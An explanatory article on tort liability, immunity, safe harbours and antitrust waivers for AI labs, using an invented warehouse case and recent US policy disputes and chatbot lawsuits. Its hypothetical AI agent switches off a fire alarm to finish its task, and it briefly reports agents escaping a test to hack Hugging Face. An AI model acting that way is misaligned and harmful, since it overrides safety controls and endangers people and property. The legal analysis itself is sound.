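# Legal Immunity and Safe Harbours for AI Labs

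## What would legal immunity protect an AI lab from?

An AI lab is a company that trains advanced AI models; most bills call it a developer. In the United States, people wrongfully injured by a company can usually sue it for money, and AI labs have no general exemption. Legal immunity would give them one, while a safe harbour would give one only to labs that meet stated conditions, such as letting outsiders test their models. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress to refuse the labs any liability exemption, as FedScoop reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. "Exemption" can mean several different things, and an invented case helps to tell them apart.

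Suppose a warehouse company puts an AI agent in charge of its building. An agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. This one runs on a model licensed from a lab, and the warehouse company is a deployer, a business that builds a lab's model into its own operations. The agent's job is to keep the forklift batteries charged. One night an overheating alarm keeps interrupting the charging, so the agent switches the alarm off. A battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the furniture workshop next door. The workshop's owner, who has never dealt with the warehouse company or the lab, is burned and loses her building and stock. Her losses total $10 million: $7 million in property, $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings, and $2 million that a jury would assign to her pain and suffering.

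### What the furniture maker would have to prove

Her lawsuit would be a tort claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed much of it, case by case. It compensates people for wrongful injuries, deters conduct that might cause them, and can also punish those responsible.

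She does not need a contract with the lab. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call torts "the law of duties", as distinct from contracts, "the law of deals". A tort duty does not depend on anyone having agreed to it. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, makes the same point about AI developers, arguing that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

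The commonest tort is negligence, which means carelessness that injures someone. To win on it, the furniture maker must establish four things.

The lab must have owed her a *duty* of reasonable care. This is fairly easy to show for burns and a ruined building, because the general duty covers physical injury and property damage. If she had lost only money, her claim would probably fail here. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the developer owes the customer no duty of care. In the classic precedent, *Ultramares v. Touche*, a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit, and the court refused it any recovery because it had no special relationship with the accountants. AI agents could realistically cause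 purely financial losses. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent someone's money without authorisation. For many such losses, a stranger has little claim against the lab even without an immunity law.

*Breach.* The lab must have fallen short of its duty. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. If the furniture maker's lawyers discover that the lab never tested whether its model would disable safety equipment to finish a task, and that a careful lab would have done so, the failure to test is evidence of breach.

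*Causation.* She must show that the fire would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually depends on whether the lab could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. The lab's carelessness must have caused the fire, not just its model, so she has to persuade the jury that the missing test would have exposed the fault and that the lab would then have fixed it or held the model back. This can be hard to show because AI models are so opaque, but Ramakrishnan points out that courts often require less proof of causation when the proof of carelessness is strong. The lab will no doubt reply that the real cause was the warehouse company's decision to let software control a fire alarm.

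*Damage.* She can easily prove this. Compensatory damages aim to restore her to her position before the fire, and can include the $2 million for pain and suffering. If the lab behaved outrageously, the jury may add punitive damages.

She can also sue the warehouse company for negligence and does not have to choose between it and the lab, though the lab is likely to have more money.

### When carefulness is no defence

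Negligence depends on how the defendant behaved, but under strict liability the lab would have to pay for the fire even if it had tested the model for a year and taken every known precaution. The furniture maker would still have to prove causation and damage. Courts have long applied strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, the textbook example, and some scholars would extend it to advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is currently the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

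Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover from the commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. The injured person must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than the injured person can.

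The outcome then depends on what "defective" means. Liability is strict for a manufacturing fault, such as a crack in one unit. The fault in the invented case is one of design, since every copy of the model would treat an alarm the same way. For design faults, the 1998 restatement of product liability law, an influential guide for judges, adopted a test that weighs risks against usefulness. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, describes the result as closer to negligence than to strict liability. The remaining difference can still matter in court. Under California's jury instruction on this test, once the injured person proves that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the seller must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible,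 and what it would have cost. In the invented case, they would consider whether the lab could have built a model that leaves fire alarms alone without making it much worse at everything else.

Product liability also has limits that negligence lacks. It applies only to things that someone sells or distributes, so if the lab had been running the agent in its own warehouse, the furniture maker would have a negligence claim but no product claim. Most states also have yet to settle whether software, including AI models, is a product or a service. Anyone drafting a shield still has to account for product claims, because a statute that blocks only negligence claims could still let the furniture maker sue under product liability.

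### Shields, from the strongest to the weakest

Legislatures sometimes remove or limit tort remedies. The legal scholar Betsy Grey lists laws protecting airlines after the September 11 attacks, gun manufacturers, and a range of industries during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) describes more than a dozen federal statutes, which differ considerably in how far they restrict these remedies. From here on, we assume that the lab was negligent and that under ordinary law the furniture maker would collect the full $10 million from it.

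**Blanket immunity** protects a company without requiring anything of it in return. The judge dismisses her claim against the lab early, probably before her lawyers have seen any of the lab's internal documents, and no jury considers how carefully the lab tested its model. She can still sue the warehouse company, unless the statute protects deployers too. If that company has $3 million in assets and insurance, she or her own insurer bears the remaining $7 million. Immunity this complete is unusual. Congress can limit a shield to certain defendants or claims, and can make exceptions for the worst conduct. Even the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which protects gun makers and sellers, bars only certain suits over other people's misuse of firearms.

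A **safe harbour** makes the protection conditional. Ball sketches two versions in Hyperdimensional. In one, labs accept a central regulator, something like the US Food and Drug Administration, in exchange for complete protection or a cap on their liability. In the other, the industry or a standards body writes best practices, and labs that follow them are protected from lawsuits. Labs that use their own methods can still sell their products, but they can be sued. Under either version, the furniture maker's case depends on whether the lab met the conditions rather than on whether it was careful. If the conditions included a test for agents that disable safety equipment, the lab loses its protection because it skipped that test. If they required only that the lab publish a safety plan, and it did, she recovers nothing, even though the lab's carelessness led to the fire that destroyed her workshop.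 The Child Safety Lock Act of 2005 is a small existing example, which gives gun owners some protection from liability if they secure their weapons with a storage or safety device.

A **higher fault standard** lets her sue but requires her to prove something worse than carelessness. This is usually gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care, or recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A lab that merely failed to test would now win. But if one of its engineers had written a memo reporting that the model switched off alarms in trials, and managers had released it unchanged, she could recover in full. She could quite possibly get punitive damages too, since conscious disregard of a known danger is also grounds for those. Her case would therefore depend on what people inside the lab knew and whether anyone wrote it down.

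A **damages cap** limits the award without changing who is at fault. Its effect depends on both its size and what it covers. If only pain and suffering damages were capped, at $500,000, the furniture maker would lose $1.5 million of her $2 million in that category and collect $8.5 million overall. If all damages were capped at $1 million, she would collect a tenth of her loss even after proving her whole case. Congress used the narrower kind in 1997, when it restricted charity volunteers' liability for noneconomic losses.

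Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the judge tells the jury to assume that the lab used reasonable care unless the furniture maker proves otherwise. This adds little protection in a negligence suit, because she would have to prove carelessness anyway. It matters more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overcome the presumption, or if it extends to product claims, where a lab in California would otherwise have to justify its own design. A statute can also presume more than reasonable care. The SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism technology, presumes that a company has the complete defence available to contractors who build what the government has approved. The company pays no damages unless the plaintiff overcomes that presumption.

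This ranking is rough because a low enough cap could cost the furniture maker more than a safe harbour whose conditions most labs fail to meet. Real bills also combine the devices, for instance by offering a cap to labs that meet a safe harbour's conditions.

### Who pays, and under whose law

Indemnification is a promise by someone else to pay the damages a defendant owes. If the furniture maker sues the lab and wins, she receives her $10 million from whoever made the promise. Companies often indemnify one another. Cloud computing firms, for example, routinely cover their customers for low-risk uses, as Ball mentions in Hyperdimensional. In debates about AI labs, the promise would usually come from the government, so taxpayers would bear the loss instead of the victim.

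A government can reach much the same result by making itself the defendant. The National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976 barred injured people from suing vaccine makers and made them claim against the United States instead, which could in some circumstances recover the money from the manufacturer. The other variation is a compensation fund that pays people outside the courts, like the one Congress set up for victims of September 11. Both arrangements would stop the furniture maker from suing the lab, but unlike immunity alone, they would give her another way to claim compensation.

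Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Her negligence claim exists under state law, so if Congress passes a statute that displaces state tort law for AI models, she loses that claim. Unless the statute creates a federal claim to replace it, she has no basis to sue, and the lab has something very like immunity, even if the word doesn't appear in the statute. The effect depends heavily on how the statute is drafted. Congress can displace state law entirely, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or override state regulations on AI while leaving ordinary lawsuits alone. It can also override only the state laws that protect defendants less than the federal statute does. A 2020 pandemic statute protecting volunteer health workers, for example, left in place any state law that gave them greater protection.

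### What a shield leaves standing

All these devices deal with claims for damages by injured people. They do not normally prevent criminal prosecution, so prosecutors could still charge the lab or its managers if what they did before the fire was a crime. Regulators also keep their powers. If the lab had advertised its model as safe for unsupervised use while knowing it was not, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving customers, though the furniture maker would not necessarily receive any of the penalty.

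Contract claims also survive immunity. The warehouse company can hold the lab to whatever the licence promised, and if it has had to pay the furniture maker, it may be able to recover some of that money from the lab under the contract. The licence may promise little, though, because software companies generally offer their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in the terms of service.

### Two other kinds of protection that go by similar names

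An antitrust waiver lets competitors coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains why labs worry. If several of them agreed to pause development after finding a dangerous capability, a court might well treat the agreement as a conspiracy among rivals to restrict output. Felstead discusses remedies including an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on an existing one for cybersecurity threats, and an amendment to a statute that already treats joint research more leniently and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Some cooperation may need no waiver.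 Federal guidance from 2014 treats the exchange of technical data on cyber threats as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it does not necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

An antitrust waiver would not affect the furniture maker's right to sue. Suppose the lab and two rivals had learned of the alarm fault in the spring and agreed to withhold their models until they had repaired it. The waiver would protect them from antitrust officials and from customers complaining that the agreement had restricted competition. If the repair failed and the workshop burned anyway, she could sue exactly as before. This kind of waiver is easy to confuse with immunity from lawsuits like hers because people use the same word for both. FedScoop quotes Bessent objecting to "a waiver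 on liability" days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

"Safe harbour" is similarly ambiguous, since independent researchers use it to mean protection *from* the labs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) criticises leading AI companies for terms of service that prohibit much of the testing that would reveal safety flaws. Researchers who do this testing anyway risk losing their accounts or being sued under computer-misuse or copyright law. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for good-faith testing, and *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests safe harbours for researchers as a near-term step. Such a rule would protect an outsider who,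 months before the fire, had coaxed the lab's model into switching off an alarm and reported it. It would not protect the lab from the furniture maker, whose lawyers could use that report against the lab.

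## What did the Treasury Secretary refuse, and what had the labs asked for?

At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 15 September 2026, Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked Scott Bessent what the Trump administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent said his department had worked on it constantly since Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led to an April meeting between him and the heads of several banks. He then said the government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". When Vargas asked him to expand, he called an exemption a "blank check" and, according to FedScoop, encouraged members of both houses not to consider one. He refused again on CNBC on 21 September.

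### Bessent's three claims

Bessent first told the committee that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This is the deterrence argument for tort law, that a company that expects to pay for injuries will spend money on preventing them. Taken literally, his words describe strict liability, under which the owner of the burned furniture workshop would win without proving that the lab had skipped a test. Since the discussion was about exempting labs from existing law, he probably meant only that this law should continue to apply to them. At the same hearing he described another government tool, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury oversees with the federal cybersecurity agency and that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

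On CNBC he also accused the labs of inconsistency. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him asking viewers to imagine labs, or "a sitting employee", warning of a 10% chance of extinction while the labs also wanted to be relieved of liability. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, not from the company. The general argument is quite strong, because the more dangerous a company believes its product to be, the harder it is to explain why somebody else should bear the losses. But it applies only to a lab that both gives the warning and seeks the protection.

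Bessent also said that the government could not absolve the labs and take responsibility itself, an arrangement closer to indemnification than to immunity. He blamed OpenAI's management for the July incident in which the company's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His point was that people, not the software, are responsible for what the software does.

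The third claim was that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". A single lab can, and Anthropic has since done so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a lab that waits alone may fall behind rivals that don't. In September Amodei had proposed that the labs slow down together, which, as Mondaq points out, may raise greater antitrust concerns than one lab's decision to wait.

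If the labs really fear catastrophe, it is fair to criticise them for not accepting the commercial cost of waiting. But Amodei's legal question is whether a lab may agree with Google and OpenAI on when to stop, and a lab's freedom to stop on its own doesn't answer that.

### The waiver that Amodei wanted

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, three days before the hearing. He feared that within six to twelve months, AI agents pursuing goals their makers never intended could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each leading lab would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement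 with authoritarian ones.

The waiver is part of the second step. According to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated these discussions or at least enabled them. Officials would have to issue the waiver but would not have to attend. The waiver would cover conversations between companies, not claims by injured people.

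The waiver may not have been as narrow as Amodei called it. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and says that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Such discussions would go beyond exchanging notes about a faulty alarm response. By 7 October the industry's request had certainly become broad. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a wide exemption from antitrust liability so that they could pursue a coordinated slowdown. Before then, senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought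 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The labs were asking for an exemption from a kind of liability. Companies that break antitrust law can owe damages, so on a generous reading "a waiver on liability" loosely describes what Amodei requested. But Bessent's reason, that creators should pay for what they build, concerns people injured by products, and an antitrust waiver leaves their claims alone. Wright suggests that Bessent saw the waiver as a slippery slope to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Bessent did mention regulatory capture at the hearing, but by FedScoop's account he was arguing for more American open-source models at the time. It seems more likely that he had treated two different requests as one.

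On the same day, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised an objection that does address the antitrust request. Speaking at Georgetown University, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies come to Washington wanting both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. As reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he reasoned that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, so regulation keeps newcomers out, and an exemption would then let the companies already in the market cooperate. He called the combination "moat-digging". His objection does not bear on whether an injured person can sue. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, offered this as a personal opinion and said that the president would set federal policy on AI.

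Other officials thought the waiver was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. The labs still have some reason for concern, because although the department can review a proposed collaboration in advance or publish guidance, doing so commits only the federal agencies to their own view of the law. State enforcers and private companies can still sue, and judges may find the guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

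### What the labs have said about injured people's claims

Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November, proposing five elements for federal legislation. They include risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or uses one internally, independent tests that could lead the government to block a release, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. In a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi, Amodei also wrote that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

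The second statement rules out blanket immunity and also any safe harbour that a lab could earn just by complying with regulation. If a federal statute had required twenty tests, none of them concerning fire alarms, and the lab had passed them all, the furniture maker would lose under a compliance safe harbour. On Amodei's principle, she could still argue that a careful company would have run a twenty-first test.

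Amodei's position is still milder than Bessent's phrase about creators being liable for what they build. He would hold companies responsible "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", which is the negligence standard, and would apportion responsibility by fault. Apportionment can matter a good deal to an injured person. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame for the $10 million fire on the lab and 40% on the warehouse company, which has only $3 million. If each defendant owes only its own share, she collects $6 million from the lab and $3 million from the warehouse company, leaving her $1 million short. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $10 million from the lab, which would then have to recover what it could from the warehouse company. Amodei does not specify a rule in that passage, but his wording fits better with each defendant owing only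 its own share.

The essay is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic wanted in September, because it appeared eleven weeks after Bessent's testimony, when opposing tort immunity had become the politically safe position. But it is consistent with the September request, which concerned only antitrust. Amodei and Bessent still disagree about whether liability is enough without regulation. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think it isn't.

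OpenAI, by contrast, asked for liability protections in March 2025, when it answered a White House call for ideas for what became the administration's AI Action Plan. Its submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, run through the Commerce Department. Companies would share what they were learning about risks and capabilities. In return, they would get relief from the growing number of state bills, which OpenAI put at 781 that year. Under the heading of preemption, the company asked the government to give participants "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Its example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed the year before.

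Here a leading lab asks the federal government for something that Bessent could reasonably call a liability exemption. Its extent is unclear. "Including" implies protections beyond preemption, but OpenAI did not list them. OpenAI justifies the idea as a benefit to "AI companies of all sizes", although the sentence begins with a sandbox for start-ups, where new companies can experiment under lighter rules, and could be read as applying only to them. OpenAI wanted to free companies from the uncertainty that "some state-based liability regimes" create. That phrase might cover only AI statutes like California's, or it might extend to ordinary negligence suits, which are also matters of state law. To receive protection, a company would have had to take part by sharing information with the government, but the submission did not make protection depend on passing any safety test.

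Then in April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for some mass-casualty harms. Bessent's charge of inconsistency is strong here, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that AI might pose significant risk if companies and governments carry on as before. A company that holds that view has to explain why it backs a limit on its liability for mass deaths. It could argue that conditions attached to the limit would prevent more harm than lawsuits would, but it would have to show this for the particular conditions.

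Yet OpenAI was not the lab pressing for the waiver in September. On the day of Bessent's testimony, Bloomberg reported Lehane's view that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need the waiver to talk about safety, and that they had been doing so for several weeks. OpenAI had also changed its approach to preemption. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June 2026 that the company now wanted Congress to build on state AI laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported.

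When Bessent spoke of "these labs", he combined the positions of two companies. Anthropic had asked for an antitrust waiver and afterwards opposed any weakening of tort law. OpenAI had sought protection from liability, federally in 2025 and in Illinois in 2026, and said it did not need the antitrust waiver. Bessent's account of what the labs wanted is a fair description of OpenAI's lobbying over the previous eighteen months, but it is wrong about the essay that prompted the exchange.

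### The White House's own proposals

Six months before the hearing, the administration had sent Congress recommendations that point partly the other way. The White House's *National Policy Framework Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, briefly lists what Congress should and should not put into a federal AI law. Two items concern liability directly.

One is in the part about protecting children, where the White House advises Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. This advice concerns new duties that Congress might write for services that children use, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Bessent's defence of existing grounds for suing.

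The other item, in the part on preemption, is harder to reconcile with Bessent's position. The White House recommends that states should not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party’s unlawful conduct involving their models". In a variation on the warehouse example, the agent works properly until an arsonist persuades it to switch off the alarm and then sets the fire himself. Bessent's principle would make the lab liable, because it built a model that a criminal could persuade to disable safety equipment. Under the White House's recommendation, Illinois or California could not penalise the lab for what the arsonist did.

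Whether the furniture maker could still sue depends on what "penalize" means. A fine is plainly a penalty, and so, more or less, are punitive damages. Compensation for a burned building is not a penalty in the ordinary sense, because it only restores what she lost. A statute that used the word in that sense would stop a state from fining the lab but leave her $10 million claim intact. The lab's lawyers would certainly argue that a $10 million judgment punishes the company whatever the court calls it, and a drafter who agreed could word the statute to bar her claim too. The same question arises for the harms that worry many people most, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen, because they also involve a third party breaking the law.

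The original version of the fire involves no criminal, so the third-party item would probably not apply unless the warehouse company's own carelessness counted as "unlawful conduct". Another item might apply, because the White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it describes as inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy. If a state court holds that a careful lab would have run a particular test before release, the lab can argue that the state is regulating how it develops models.

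But the White House would preserve the states' traditional powers to "enforce laws of general applicability against AI developers and users". Negligence law is among the most general, applying to drivers and dentists as much as to software companies, so on the natural reading her suit survives. Still, the White House uses the phrase "police powers" here, which suggests enforcement by state officials more than private lawsuits, and its examples are laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Lawyers could draft a bill that kept her claim or one that abolished it, and defend either as faithful to this text.

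The two positions are compatible if Congress preempts only state rules and penalties specific to AI, and expressly preserves people's right to sue for damages under ordinary tort law. If preemption also blocked those suits, the labs would in effect have the exemption that Bessent refused. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI listed preemption among the "liability protections" it wanted.

Elsewhere in its policy, the administration has worried about too much liability. The 2025 plan instructs the FTC to review investigations begun under earlier administrations so that they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. That instruction concerns a regulator's cases, and a government can consistently want fewer of those while leaving private lawsuits in place. The White House does not object to every antitrust exemption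 either, since its March recommendations suggest that Congress consider letting copyright holders bargain jointly with AI companies over payment without incurring antitrust liability. It may see that case differently because copyright holders would be bargaining with the labs, whereas Amodei wanted the labs to be able to agree among themselves.

### The September accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the hearing, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. They agreed on four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

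The passages of the accord in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't mention liability. They begin with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which resembles what Bessent had been saying. But responsibility here means good management, and it doesn't give injured people a right to payment or protect the labs from their claims. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), there are no penalties for breaking the commitments and no mechanism to enforce them.

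The six companies' public promise to monitor their models and hire outside auditors could still be used in a lawsuit, as some evidence of what a reasonably careful lab would do. If the lab in the warehouse case had signed and then never appointed an auditor, the furniture maker's lawyers would want the jury to know. A lab that had kept all four promises would also want to tell the jury. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law one day. If Congress did so, it would have to decide whether a lab that followed them could still be sued. Amodei answered yes to that question in November.

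### Who decides

A Treasury Secretary cannot grant the labs immunity from tort claims or prevent them from getting it. Congress can pass an exemption over his objection, and the president decides whether to sign or veto it. The committee Bessent addressed also has a limited role, because it mainly handles banking, insurance and housing, while bills about antitrust and the civil courts usually go to the Judiciary committees. State legislatures can pass their own liability shields without consulting Washington. Bessent's appeal to "both houses" had no bearing on SB 3444, which was before the Illinois legislature.

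The executive branch has more direct power over antitrust, since the Justice Department and the FTC decide which cases to bring and can tell companies in advance what they consider lawful. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore a more immediate obstacle to Anthropic's actual request than Bessent's refusal was. But only Congress can create a true exemption, which would also stop private parties from suing under federal antitrust law.

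Bessent presented his refusal on CNBC as the administration's position, which makes it more awkward for the White House to endorse a bill containing an explicit shield. It also gives members of Congress who oppose a shield a Republican Treasury Secretary to quote. His statement would do much less to stop a preemption clause that bars tort suits without mentioning immunity, particularly since the White House's own recommendations leave room for such a clause.

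He also cannot make the labs more liable than they already are, because refusing an exemption leaves the law unchanged. If the furniture maker cannot prove her case under that law, the lab pays her nothing, whether or not Congress grants it immunity.

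## When can an AI lab be held liable today?

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when an AI model injures someone, so people who sue AI labs rely mainly on negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. Some of these suits have settled, but none of the leading ones has produced a verdict, and judges have only begun to work out how existing law applies to AI. Anthropic has warned that liability for what autonomous AI does is still an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

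### The lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the early rulings come from suits over conversations with chatbots. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its two founders and Google. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project alleged that Google had given the developer significant help while knowing the product was harmful.

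The defendants asked the court to throw the case out. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case* (2025). A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death, and no jury considered that question. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar suits on undisclosed terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) records that a federal judge in Orlando then dismissed the suit.

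The settlements set no precedent for other courts, but they are some evidence that existing law has force, since companies settle partly to avoid the risk of losing at trial. Blanket immunity would have removed that risk.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the leading case against one of the largest labs. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged and even instructed him, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. Among other claims, they argue that OpenAI is strictly liable under California's consumer expectations test, which treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California plaintiffs can use this test as an alternative to one that weighs a product's risks against its benefits.

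In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', for one judge to manage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down the eight that the lawyers described in their request for the grouping. Five are for the wrongful deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include a claim that OpenAI was negligent simply because it broke a safety statute. In late May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still listed the main legal disputes in these cases as open.

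One of the twelve is closer to the furniture maker's case than the others, because the victim suffered from somebody else's use of a model. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The bank acting for Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI objected to facing both suits, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal one continue. He reasoned that the model might have caused one death without causing the other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but he did not rule on whether it caused either.

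OpenAI also faces suits in a Florida federal court from survivors and victims' families over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it asked the judge to dismiss them. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked again in late November, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

### Is a model a product?

In Florida, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Field (2026) puts it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The alternative is to treat a chatbot as a service that delivers speech to its users. Conway took a middle position in *Garcia*, treating Character.AI as a product insofar as the mother complained of defects in the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not insofar as she complained of the ideas in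 the conversations.

That line is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's design consists largely of what it tends to say. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in 2025, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs. After OpenAI launched a new model in 2024, they say, the chatbot began advising him on doses and combinations as if it were a doctor. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of skipping safety tests to keep up with Google. Their complaint concerns both the words their son read and the design of the product, and the earlier refusals are evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer version.

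The warehouse agent is more like a product, since it runs equipment and rarely talks to people. The lab could reply that it sells access to a model on its own servers, which looks more like a service. If a court accepted that argument, the furniture maker would have only her negligence claim left.

### Speech, and Section 230

The First Amendment could protect labs far more. If it covers what a chatbot writes, most tort claims over the text, including negligence, would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the protection applies. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises her analysis as cursory in *Garcia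 v. Character Technologies, Inc* and points out that judges have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Garcia's lawyers answer that expression requires human intention, which a chatbot's output lacks. Defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the parties settled before any higher court had ruled.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. A novelist means something by a novel that distresses a reader, but nobody at OpenAI wrote or read the chatbot's messages to Adam Raine. But people also have a right to receive information, and if chatbot text never counted as speech, a government could punish a lab for answers it dislikes. Whatever the courts decide, the speech defence would be little help in the warehouse case, because a command that switches off an alarm is an action, much like switching it off by hand.

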